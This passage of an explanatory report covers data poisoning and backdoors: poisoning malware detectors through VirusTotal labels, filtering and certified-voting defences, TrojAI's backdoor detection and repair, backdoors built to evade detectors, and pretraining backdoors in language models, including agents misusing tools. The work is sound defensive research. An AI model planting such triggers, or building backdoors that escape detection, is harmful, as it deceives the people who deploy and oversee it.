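| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

The paper's abstract reports the 92.08% with a poisoning rate of 0.06% per target. The detectors that produced that result were trained on poisoned data for all 60 targets at once, which made up 3.711% of the training data. Only two tests used a single target, one with the WannaCry ransomware and one with a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software. At 0.06%, all eight detectors misclassified both. At 0.004%, with labels from 13 products, four detectors classified the ransomware as benign and six flagged the Kaspersky component as malware.

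An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the attack, because the detectors' average F1 score on clean files was 97.43% without poisoning and at least 97.28% in every poisoned setting.

### From the experiment to products in use

Yang and colleagues also submitted 60 altered files to VirusTotal itself. An average of 25.90 products flagged each altered harmless program, while none had flagged the originals. For altered malware, the average fell from 52.40 to 29.43. A dataset builder with a threshold of 10 would therefore mislabel the typical altered harmless program but still label the typical altered malware correctly. Making malware pass as harmless, which is more dangerous, worked only with labels from Defender or the 13 chosen products.

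The attack also requires a developer who takes harmless examples from public uploads. According to Lan and colleagues, builders of Android datasets typically take these examples from Google's app store, which vets its apps, so relabelled malware would be harder to slip in.

The team trained its own copies of published detectors and put the altered files directly into the training data, so the study did not poison a deployed product or test whether a vendor's checks would have kept the files out. Lan and colleagues say they don't assume vendors retrain their main antivirus engines on public uploads. There seems to be no confirmed case of anyone using this method against a commercial detector.

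False verdicts have spread between real products, though. According to a Reuters account quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2015), Kaspersky publicised an experiment in 2010 in which VirusTotal showed its product flagging ten harmless files, and as many as 14 other companies flagged them within a week and a half. Kaspersky itself put the number of files at 20. Its competitor Dr.Web described a similar test in which half the products were flagging its harmless files after a week.

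In 2012, somebody uploaded doctored files to VirusTotal and caused false alarms at several vendors. Kaspersky Lab says it was among the victims and that nobody has established who did it. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* reported that two former employees accused the company of running such a campaign against its rivals, which the company denies. These incidents show that an error in one antivirus product can spread to another, but not that a machine-learning detector learned the error.

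The ransomware variants mentioned in the first section are a closer example. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, some of them could not run but were still labelled as ransomware. An earlier description, *added VirusTotal case-study*, states that the variants poisoned the data used by learned models. AVID lists only VirusTotal as an affected system, so the effect on any particular detector is unclear.

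### Six defences

Yang and colleagues tested six defences at the highest poisoning rate. Five were filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of files in each class before retraining.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success, 13 products | Attack success, Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.08% | 97.92% |
| Spectral signatures | Scores files along the direction of greatest spread | 86.67% | 93.13% |
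| Sphere/slab filtering | Removes files far from the centre of their class | 86.19% | 90.42% |
| Beatrix | Looks for unusual correlations between activations | 83.10% | 88.75% |
| Loss-based filtering | Removes files with suspicious loss during training | 82.14% | 88.54% |
| SCAn | Tests whether a class contains two distinct groups | 84.29% | 92.50% |
| Deep partition aggregation | Trains five models on separate data and takes a vote | 86.38% | 88.88% |

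(The defended averages differ by up to about two points from the means of the paper's own figures for the eight detectors.)

The averages hide large differences between detectors. The next table covers labels from 13 products.

| Detector | What it examines | No defence | Best defence | Worst defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER-style | Summary statistics | 93.33% | 83.33% (three filters) | 90.00% (loss-based) |
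| MalConv | Raw bytes | 88.33% | 70.00% (sphere/slab, Beatrix) | 79.33% (voting) |
| MalConv2 | Raw bytes | 86.67% | 81.67% (sphere/slab) | 95.00% (voting) |
| PE-Miner | File structure | 90.00% | 76.67% (sphere/slab) | 88.33% (three filters) |
| OpcodeTransformer | Sequence of instructions | 100% | 86.00% (voting) | 93.33% (loss-based) |
| MalGraph | Graph of the program | 90.00% | 66.67% (SCAn) | 91.67% (spectral, Beatrix) |
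| IMCFN | The file drawn as an image | 100% | 55.00% (loss-based) | 100% (sphere/slab) |
| InceptionV3 | The file drawn as an image | 88.33% | 81.67% (spectral) | 91.67% (loss-based) |

Loss-based filtering nearly halved attack success on IMCFN, the best result in the study, but slightly increased it on InceptionV3, which also reads files as images. With Defender labels, the largest reduction was on MalGraph, where voting lowered attack success from 98.33% to 77.33%. Each target accounts for 1.67 percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the rise from 86.67% to 95.00% on MalConv2 corresponds to about five more targets.

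A perfect filter could have removed all the poison, since 5% was more than the attacker's share. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to how closely the altered files resemble normal ones. The number of targets may also have mattered, because each class contained poison for 30 different programs and spectral signatures measures spread along only one direction. Even a filter that removed 95 of the 100 copies of every target would not have helped much, since five copies were enough for the attack to succeed 56.25% of the time in the undefended test.

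### What voting can guarantee

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proved a guarantee for the kind of voting described in the first section, using k models trained on separate parts of the data. A fixed calculation on each file's contents assigns it to a part, so adding a file can't move any of the others. Training on the same part must also always produce the same model.

An inserted file can therefore switch at most one vote, which narrows the gap between the two leading labels by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is safe against

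$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

inserted files, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the owner first subtracts one from the gap. With two labels and an odd k, ties can't happen.)

Yang and colleagues used k = 5.

| Vote | Gap | Inserted files certified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 0 |

Three files in three different parts could turn a unanimous vote into a 3 to 2 defeat, so no vote among five models can be guaranteed to withstand more than two changes. Altering an existing file counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion.

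The attack inserted 100 files per target and 6,000 in total, so its success doesn't contradict the proof. Splitting the data also leaves the poisoning rate in each part roughly unchanged. With five parts, each model still trains on about 20 of the 100 copies of a target.

A guarantee against 100 inserted files would require splitting the training set into at least 201 parts and a unanimous vote from the models trained on them. In this study, each model would then learn from about 840 files. A guarantee against all 6,000 inserted files would require 12,001 parts of about 14 files each. Yang and colleagues don't report how such splits would affect a malware detector, but Levine and Feizi measured the loss of accuracy on images.

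| Dataset | k | Clean accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Changes certified for at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | 23.20% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 20 |
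| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 35.64% | 4 |

Dividing the training data into more parts made the guarantee somewhat stronger for handwritten digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples, but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, it reduced both accuracy and the typical guarantee, because models trained on too little data disagree with each other and the gap in votes shrinks.

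A second version of the method certified at least half of CIFAR-10 against 392 false labels, with 89.02% accuracy. It assumes that only the labels can be false, so every model can learn general features from all the files. That assumption fails here because the attacker also supplies the files.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents a later method that strengthens the guarantee by using each record to train several models. There may be little room to improve the guarantee further. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture holds, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when they use the learning method that needs the least data.

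### Checks before a file enters the training set

Dolejš and colleagues tested a filter that examines files before the detector learns from them. Three models, trained on a separate set of files, each inspect a different aspect of a new file, which is added to the training data only if all three agree. The filter stopped 95.6% of poisoned files and kept 84.5% of clean ones. The model that examined file structure caught 94.2% of poisoned files by itself, while the other two caught 25.0% and 18.4%.

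The 95.6% applies to the most heavily altered files, which were not the most harmful. The most lightly altered files made up 2.85% of the training data and cut the share of malware detected from 94.72% to 86.03%. The detector's ROC-AUC fell only from 0.9922 to 0.9918, and its false positive rate fell from 3.20% to 0.92%, so it mainly flagged fewer files. A lower threshold would probably restore some of the lost detections. The test was small, with 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning.

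The altered files did no noticeable harm when they were correctly labelled. Independently checking a file's label may therefore help more than examining its features more closely. Yang and colleagues recommend running doubtful files in a sandbox, an isolated computer where analysts can watch what a program does, or having a person inspect them. They also suggest recording where each file came from and limiting the number of near-copies, but they tested none of these measures. Limiting near-copies looks promising because much of the attack's strength came from using up to 100 copies of each target. An attacker could make the copies less alike, but they might then also resemble the target less.

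No vendor or outside researcher seems to have responded publicly to the study by early October 2026. In August, ESET, whose product was among the 13, commented on a different attack, in which Russian state hackers put a sentence about nuclear weapons into malware to make AI analysis tools stop reading. Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, told Help Net Security that companies should back up AI analysis with sandboxing, behavioural analysis and human experts (*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*, 2026).

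No one can do that thoroughly for every new file, so Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating on files that antivirus products disagree about or whose verdicts change suddenly. Both kinds of altered file in their VirusTotal test would qualify, since an average of 25 to 30 of the roughly 70 products flagged them. But genuinely new malware can also draw mixed verdicts, so analysts would have to examine much of that too.

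## Inspecting finished models for hidden triggers in the TrojAI programme

A company that buys a finished malware detector usually can't examine the files it was trained on, because the developer keeps them. The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, set out to find backdoors by inspecting the finished model alone. Its goal, according to IARPA's web page *TrojAI*, is software that engineers can run on a model before they deploy it. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), says that detection is feasible but not simple, and that nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely.

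### Blind tests on 19,264 models

Four groups, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, built the detectors. NIST and three partner institutions trained the models to be inspected and ran the tests in rounds, most of which covered a single kind of task.

1. The testers trained a set of models, put backdoors in about half of them and published some of the models with the answers.
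2. A team used the published models to build a detector and sent it to NIST as a self-contained program.
3. NIST ran the program on models it had kept secret, inside a virtual machine with no network connection.
4. The team received its scores and could try again after about 12 hours.

In what NIST calls sequestered testing, the teams did not receive the secret models. With access, people could have examined the models by hand, and the programme wanted software that works unaided.

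| Domain | Models | Task | Example of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,882 | Judging sentiment, picking out names, answering questions | A word or phrase changes the answer |
| Image classification | 6,790 | Recognising traffic signs in street scenes | A coloured polygon changes the label |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | Recognising malware and botnet traffic | Chosen values in a PDF's features make malware pass as harmless |
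| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | Steering an agent to a goal | A cross-shaped pattern makes the agent enter lava |
| Object detection | 918 | Locating objects in a picture | A patch on a zebra makes the model miss that zebra |
| Large language models | 194 | Continuing text and following instructions | A phrase makes the model add an advertisement |

The testers made many triggers conditional. In some image rounds, a polygon changed the label only if it was on one class of sign, in one place or in one colour. They also put polygons on other signs and kept the correct labels, so that the model had to learn the exact condition.

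In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples, so the testers poisoned the rewards. An agent in a simple grid world normally earned its reward by reaching a green square. Once it had seen the trigger pattern, it earned the reward by entering lava. In a more realistic simulation, a wheeled robot learned to head for an obstacle when other moving objects flanked or followed it.

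The PDF models received 135 measurements of each file, such as its page count and number of JavaScript objects. The testers picked 3 to 30 of the most influential measurements and set them to particular values in harmless files, which kept their correct labels. They used only combinations of values that a real PDF could have. The network traffic models read the first 784 bytes of a session as a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, and the testers confined the trigger to bytes they could change without making the packets invalid.

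NIST first ranked the detectors by cross-entropy, which is −ln p for each model, where p is the probability the detector gave the correct answer. A detector that always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. One that assigns a 99% probability of a backdoor to a clean model scores 4.6 on that model, so a few confident mistakes can greatly worsen the average. In the second image round, one detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19. Teams spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, and the programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure.

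### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's weights, without running the model on any input.

1. The defender collects reference models, some known to be clean and some known to have backdoors.
2. For each layer, a program arranges the weights in a matrix and computes summary numbers. These include the smallest and largest weights, their average and spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
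3. The defender trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups of models apart by these numbers.
4. The program computes the same numbers for the suspect model, and the classifier scores it.

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes the position of many weights but not the model's outputs. The averages and singular values of the weights also stay the same, but a classifier that looks for triggers by comparing individual weights can go wrong.

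One team sorted the weights of each layer by size so that models could be compared even if their weight positions didn't match. On small digit classifiers trained from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On the ResNet models of the September 2022 image round, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. Models in the TrojAI rounds typically started from published, pre-trained weights, so the positions probably still matched across models, and sorting discarded that information.

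Sometimes the last layer is enough. It has one row of weights for each label, and if a trigger sends every kind of picture to one label, that label's row tends to accumulate large positive weights. A team at the University of California, San Diego, added up each row and applied Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier:

$$Q=\frac{\text{largest sum}-\text{second-largest sum}}{\text{largest sum}-\text{smallest sum}}$$

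Suppose the sums for five labels are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. Then Q is 1.8/2.1, or about 0.86, which is high enough to flag the label with 3.0 as suspicious. The test works less well for a trigger that affects only one class, because the row then has less to learn.

Weight analysis did best on small models. On the PDF malware detectors, which had only two to seven layers, summary statistics gave a ROC-AUC of 0.99, and processing all the models took about ten minutes. Boston University reached up to 0.99 in the same round by measuring how strongly each input feature influenced the output. A third method, which used histograms of weights and singular values, scored only 0.67.

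### Why large models are harder

A neuron responds to the sum of many weighted inputs. If a backdoor has to raise that sum by 1 when the trigger is present, it can do so by changing 100 weights by 0.01 each or 10,000 weights by 0.0001 each. The smaller changes are hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between two trained models. A large model that performs a simple task also has many weights that contribute little to that task, and a backdoor can use those without lowering accuracy.

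Larger models also have more features to compare, but defenders tend to have fewer of these models for reference. The first image round came with 1,000 published models and the first language-model round with 12. With thousands of features and only 12 models, a classifier can easily find a rule that separates them by chance.

Reese and colleagues report that, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed, detection became less accurate as models grew, but they caution that the architecture and the number of features also changed. The scores from the different rounds suggest that size is only part of the explanation. The table gives the best ROC-AUC reported for each approach, with a dash where the chapters on the two approaches give no figure. Model sizes are averages over all the models in a round.

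| Round | Average model size | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 103 MB | – | 0.91 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 13 MB | – | 0.95 |
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 252 MB | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 149 MB | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 145 MB | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | – |
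| Object detection, February 2023 | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Fixed lava grid, July 2023 | 0.3 MB | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 572 MB | 0.97 | – |
| Random lava grid, August 2023 | 69 MB | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 8 MB | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, early 2024 | 61 MB | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12.7 GB | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis scored 0.97 on question-answering models but only 0.75 on the object detectors of February 2023, although the question-answering models were almost twice as large. A linear classifier scored 0.96 in the earlier object-detection round but 0.52, close to guessing, in the later one. The earlier round used one dataset and two architectures, while the later one used several datasets and more architectures. Variety among clean models probably lowered the scores at least as much as model size did, because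 it hides the differences that a backdoor makes.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. The approach goes back to Neural Cleanse, a method published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each possible target label t, the program takes clean pictures xᵢ and solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta\big((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot\Delta\big),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

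Here Δ is a pattern and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The pattern replaces the original pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term rewards a pattern that makes the model label every picture t. The second term penalises large patterns by adding up the mask values, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

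1. The program starts with a random mask and pattern for one label.
2. It uses gradients to adjust both until almost every picture gets that label, while keeping the mask small.
3. It repeats the search for every other label.
4. It compares the sizes of the masks and flags a label whose mask is much smaller than the rest.

Suppose the vehicle classifier had ten labels. Making it label every vehicle a bus, a van or a tank might mean replacing hundreds of pixels, since the program has to draw something like that vehicle's features. Making it label every vehicle a "truck" might take only 40, because the classifier has already learned to respond to the orange square. The reconstructed pattern may only roughly resemble the square, but its small size reveals the backdoor.

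The method needs some clean pictures but no reference models. It also gives the owner a pattern to test, whereas weight analysis gives only a score.

It assumes a small, fixed trigger, though, which rules out a colour filter over the whole picture. UNICORN, a later method, therefore also learns how to transform the picture before it applies the mask. Some backdoors need both a patch in a picture and a word in the accompanying question. TIJO searches for the two together, which raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on a separate set of test models.

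### The cost of searching

Trigger inversion takes much longer than weight analysis because it has to run the model many times for each label. Conditional triggers multiply the work. If a trigger turns only one class into one other class, the search has to cover 90 pairs in a model with 10 classes and 9,900 in a model with 100.

K-Arm, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, saves time by not finishing every search. It works on one label for a few steps, then chooses the next according to how small each label's trigger has become and how fast it is shrinking. The choice is partly random, so labels whose triggers shrink slowly at first can still be chosen again. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every label fully.

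Object detectors are even harder to scan, because one picture can contain many objects and the model evaluates many possible boxes around them. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per model, but the August 2022 round allowed only ten minutes. ODSCAN, from the same group, first selects the pairs of classes most likely to be involved. It then searches only for polygonal triggers, starting with all the boxes and soon dropping those that respond weakly. It finished in a few hundred seconds per model and scored 0.95 in that round and 0.93 in the harder one that followed.

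The reinforcement-learning scores in the table come from SRI's method, which measures how each part of the agent's view influences its next move and doesn't reconstruct a trigger. In one example, lava ahead made a clean agent less likely to move forward, but had no such effect on a backdoored agent. A detector built for the fixed grid scored 0.98 on the random grids without retuning.

### Searching for words

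A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make a word slightly more like another. DBS, a method for text models, solves this by inserting a blend of all the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the model's vocabulary. The share of token i in the blend is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the search adjusts the scores z, and T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27% at T = 1, but 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 0.2. The program starts at a high temperature, where the search can move easily between blends, and gradually lowers it so that the blend approaches a single token.

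Large language models need another approach because they can produce any text and so have no list of labels to try. BAIT, also from Purdue, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. That output might be "Michael! He is the best!", which the attacker has trained the model to answer whenever the trigger appears.

1. BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts, without knowing the trigger.
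2. It forces every answer to begin with the same token, trying each token in the vocabulary in turn.
3. It checks whether the model is likely to continue with the same next token whatever the prompt, adds that token and repeats the check.
4. If a whole sequence stays highly probable, BAIT flags the model.

A clean model made to begin its answer with "Michael" continues differently depending on the question. The backdoored model tends to finish the attacker's sentence, because its training has strongly associated those words with each other.

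BAIT and a method from SRI both scored 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024. SRI's method looks for sequences whose beginning predicts their end unusually well. The secret test set contained only 12 models, but if six had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so luck is unlikely to explain the scores. However, the models were similar. All came from the same version of Llama 2, and the backdoored ones used fixed random sentences as both triggers and outputs.

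Reese and colleagues acknowledge that fixed phrases made detection very easy. One model always followed the word "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", because that was its trigger. For later rounds, the testers therefore trained models to answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product. The wording of the advertisement varied with the question, so BAIT has no fixed sentence to find. The chapter on trigger inversion reports no scores for these models.

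A trigger can also be a topic, such as computer science, rather than a particular word. One group built backdoors of this kind by editing the weights of language models. The programme concluded overall that large language models remain an unsolved security problem, partly because there are too many possible inputs to search.

### Detectors fitted to one round

A detector could do well in a round by learning the peculiarities of that round's models. The testers checked for this in two ways, using cross-entropy as the measure.

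Several detectors did better on the published models than on the secret test models or a third set, the holdout models, which the teams could not submit to freely. In the image round of February 2021, three successive entries from the Purdue team did very well on the published models and badly on the rest. The team's next entry did worse on the published models but better on the secret ones, and it was the first to meet the round's target. Detectors did not score noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the teams don't seem to have learned the test set through repeated submissions.

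The testers then ran detectors from three image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other rounds. Arm's December entries did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the other two. SRI's February entries did well on February's models but not on the earlier ones. Purdue's entries became better at handling models from other rounds, and some of its February entries also worked well on the August models and reasonably well on December's.

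All three rounds involved image classification, so the differences between them were limited. Moving to a new domain took the teams substantial further work, even when they kept the same general idea. NIST warns on its *Results* page that a leaderboard score applies only to that dataset and doesn't indicate how good a detector is in general. A defence ministry that wants to inspect a new kind of model therefore needs its own test set of clean and backdoored models of that kind.

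### Natural trojans and false alarms

A model can develop something like a backdoor without an attacker. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. Someone who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger, so it matters to a buyer, but it isn't evidence that the supplier tampered with the model.

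Trigger inversion often finds these weaknesses and flags the clean models that contain them. Ex-Ray, a check that runs after the search, tries to distinguish the weaknesses from planted triggers. For example, if the search finds a pattern that makes the classifier mistake armoured vehicles for trucks, Ex-Ray tries to determine whether the pattern was planted.

1. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. If it swaps the activations of these neurons between a picture of an armoured vehicle and a picture of a truck, the labels swap too.
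2. It does the same for armoured vehicles with and without the pattern.
3. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the pattern works by imitating real features of a truck, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural.

An orange square would mostly act on other neurons, so the model would stay under suspicion. Ex-Ray raised the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another scanner, ABS, by between 17% and 41%.

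Natural triggers are common in clean models that have not gone through adversarial training, such as those in the second image round. Adversarial training makes it harder for a small pattern to change a clean model's answer, so the testers made their models as robust as they reasonably could. They also made them as accurate as possible, because detectors kept flagging ordinary classification errors as backdoors. Commercial suppliers may not make their models as robust, because adversarial training can reduce accuracy substantially. The same detectors could therefore raise more false alarms on those models.

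Attackers, too, can use adversarial training to make a backdoor respond only to one exact pattern. In object detection, ODSCAN's reconstructed triggers therefore often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Patches that exploit ordinary weaknesses in clean models can also work more than half the time, so ODSCAN also had to compare the model's confidence in individual boxes.

About half of the programme's models had backdoors, which is more than almost any buyer would expect. When backdoors are rare, most of the models that a detector flags may be clean, as with the flagged photographs in the first section. Someone then has to examine each flagged model, and can start with the pattern from trigger inversion.

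### Backdoors designed to escape detection

In most TrojAI rounds, the testers didn't adapt their backdoors to the leading detectors, but the organisers of a separate competition in 2022 did. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes how they made backdoors in image models harder to find. They started each backdoored model from the weights of a clean one and penalised differences from clean models during training. They also trained each backdoored model to respond only to the exact trigger.

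Neural Cleanse had a ROC-AUC of 0.737 on these models, and the winning entry had 0.9998. However, participants could study labelled examples from the same training process, which a real buyer would rarely have.

In another part of the competition, participants built backdoors to escape three known detectors. The best of the three scored 0.941 on standard backdoors, but the best score against the winning entry was 0.493, no better than guessing, even though the triggers still had to work more than 97% of the time.

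The organisers then used one of the leading evasion methods to train 1,000 digit classifiers and challenged everyone to find the backdoors. Neural Cleanse scored 0.603 and two other established detectors about 0.49, but the two best new entries scored 1.00. The attackers had fooled the detectors they knew about but left other traces. The networks were small, the task was easy, and the attackers had no chance to adapt their method to the new detectors.

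Researchers within TrojAI also attacked trigger inversion. This method searches for the trigger by following gradients, so it succeeds when the model's response guides the search step by step towards the trigger. A team at Indiana University designed GRASP, a way of training the backdoor that reshapes this response. The trigger still worked, but gradient-based detectors no longer found it. An owner who gets a clean result from one detector should therefore also try a different kind.

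### Repair and the fidelity score

Replacing a backdoored model can be expensive, so the programme later added rounds on repair. The testers scored each repair by its fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.95 to 0.19 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81. The repair has removed 0.76/0.95 = 0.8 of the attack's success and kept 0.81/0.90 = 0.9 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

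Very different repairs can get the same score. One that keeps all the accuracy but leaves the attack working 26.6% of the time also has a fidelity of 0.72. That repair might be the better choice for a film recommender, but probably not for a classifier that identifies armoured vehicles. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so fidelity measures only how much accuracy the repair destroys.

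A model's owner can repair it by adding the reconstructed trigger to clean examples, keeping the correct labels and training the model further. With triggers found by DBS, this cut attack success on text models from 98.7% to 5.8%. SEAM, a method from another team, doesn't require a trigger. It trains the model on clean examples with random labels until both its performance on the real task and the backdoor are lost, then retrains it on the real task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

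The June 2024 image round had 24 secret test models. The table compares simple pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, with two versions of PSMA, a method from SRI.

| Method | Attack success after repair | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
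| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(The text of the same chapter gives the last figure as 0.94.) Pruning harmed the clean models even more than the backdoored ones, which is a serious drawback for owners who aren't sure their model has a backdoor.

PSMA gets its good results while leaving the backdoor in the model's weights, so the backdoor would work again if someone copied the model without this protection. Like STRIP, PSMA examines each picture as it arrives. A second network compares the model's activations on that picture with its activations on 300 reference pictures, then either rejects the picture or corrects the activations. PSMA also had to learn from 288 other traffic-sign models, half of them with known backdoors. In a separate test, attack success was 17.8% with reference pictures from the right domain. It rose to 25.7% when five of the 300 were poisoned,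 and to 29.0% when the reference pictures came from elsewhere.

Repair worked much less well on language models. The testers replaced accuracy in the formula with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a leaderboard snapshot with entries from October to December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the attack still worked 66% of the time after that repair. NIST's example program scored 0.45. The entry that weakened the backdoors most cut attack success to 40.5%, but the repaired models scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing on four-option questions.

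Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. The testers could measure attack success only because they knew which triggers they had planted. An owner can test a reconstructed trigger, but the model may contain another that the search missed. Some of the programme's image models had as many as four. Even for the known trigger, a low success rate may mean that the repair has only weakened the backdoor. In the experiments described earlier, Abad and colleagues showed that other patterns can still produce the attacker's label after the original trigger has mostly stopped working.

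Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds noise during training to limit what a backdoor can do. But it requires control of the training process, which the buyer of a finished model doesn't have.

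## Language models built on open data

The TrojAI testers planted their backdoors themselves, but an attacker who wants to poison a commercial language model first has to get text into its training data, much of which comes from the public web. The Pentagon is adopting such models through its GenAI.mil platform, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

### Where poison can enter

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in billions of tokens of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After release, many models also use retrieval, in which a search engine or a company archive supplies the model with documents in response to a user's question.

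| Stage | What the attacker needs | What changes | How the owner can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text on pages that the developer collects | The model's weights | Repair the model or train it again |
| Fine-tuning | Influence over whoever supplies the examples | The model's weights | Repeat the fine-tuning with clean examples |
| Retrieval | A document that the search will find | Only answers that draw on the document | Remove the document |

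If a maintenance manual gives a false pressure limit for a pump, a model that retrieves the manual may repeat that limit until someone deletes the file. A model that learned the limit in training can repeat it without retrieving any document. Planting a false document for retrieval is closer to evasion than to data poisoning because the attacker changes the input to a trained model.

An attacker can also combine the two. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a website that contains a trigger. A model with the matching backdoor would become unusable whenever it retrieved a page from that site.

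### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), which reports what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments to date. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text and repeated each run three times.

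The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The team chose this harmless behaviour partly because it can be measured straight after pretraining. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token at random from 50 equally likely ones. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

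Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough for the trigger to raise perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made hardly any difference to the attack's effect.

Clean text probably does little to weaken this backdoor because it almost never contains the trigger, so it rarely contradicts the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by clean text.

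The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, the team resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents misuse their tools, also reports that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. In that study, the backdoor worked even without its trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones, which would make it much easier to notice.

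The researchers do not know whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviours learned in pretraining. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. ExecutiveGov's summary, that 250 documents can backdoor a model "of any size", therefore goes beyond the evidence.

### Why a fixed number defeats an assumed rate

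Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker who poisons pretraining data controls a share of it, such as 0.1%. The next table compares that assumption with 250 poisoned documents. In the last two columns, clean documents are assumed to average 1,680 tokens, the same as Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents.

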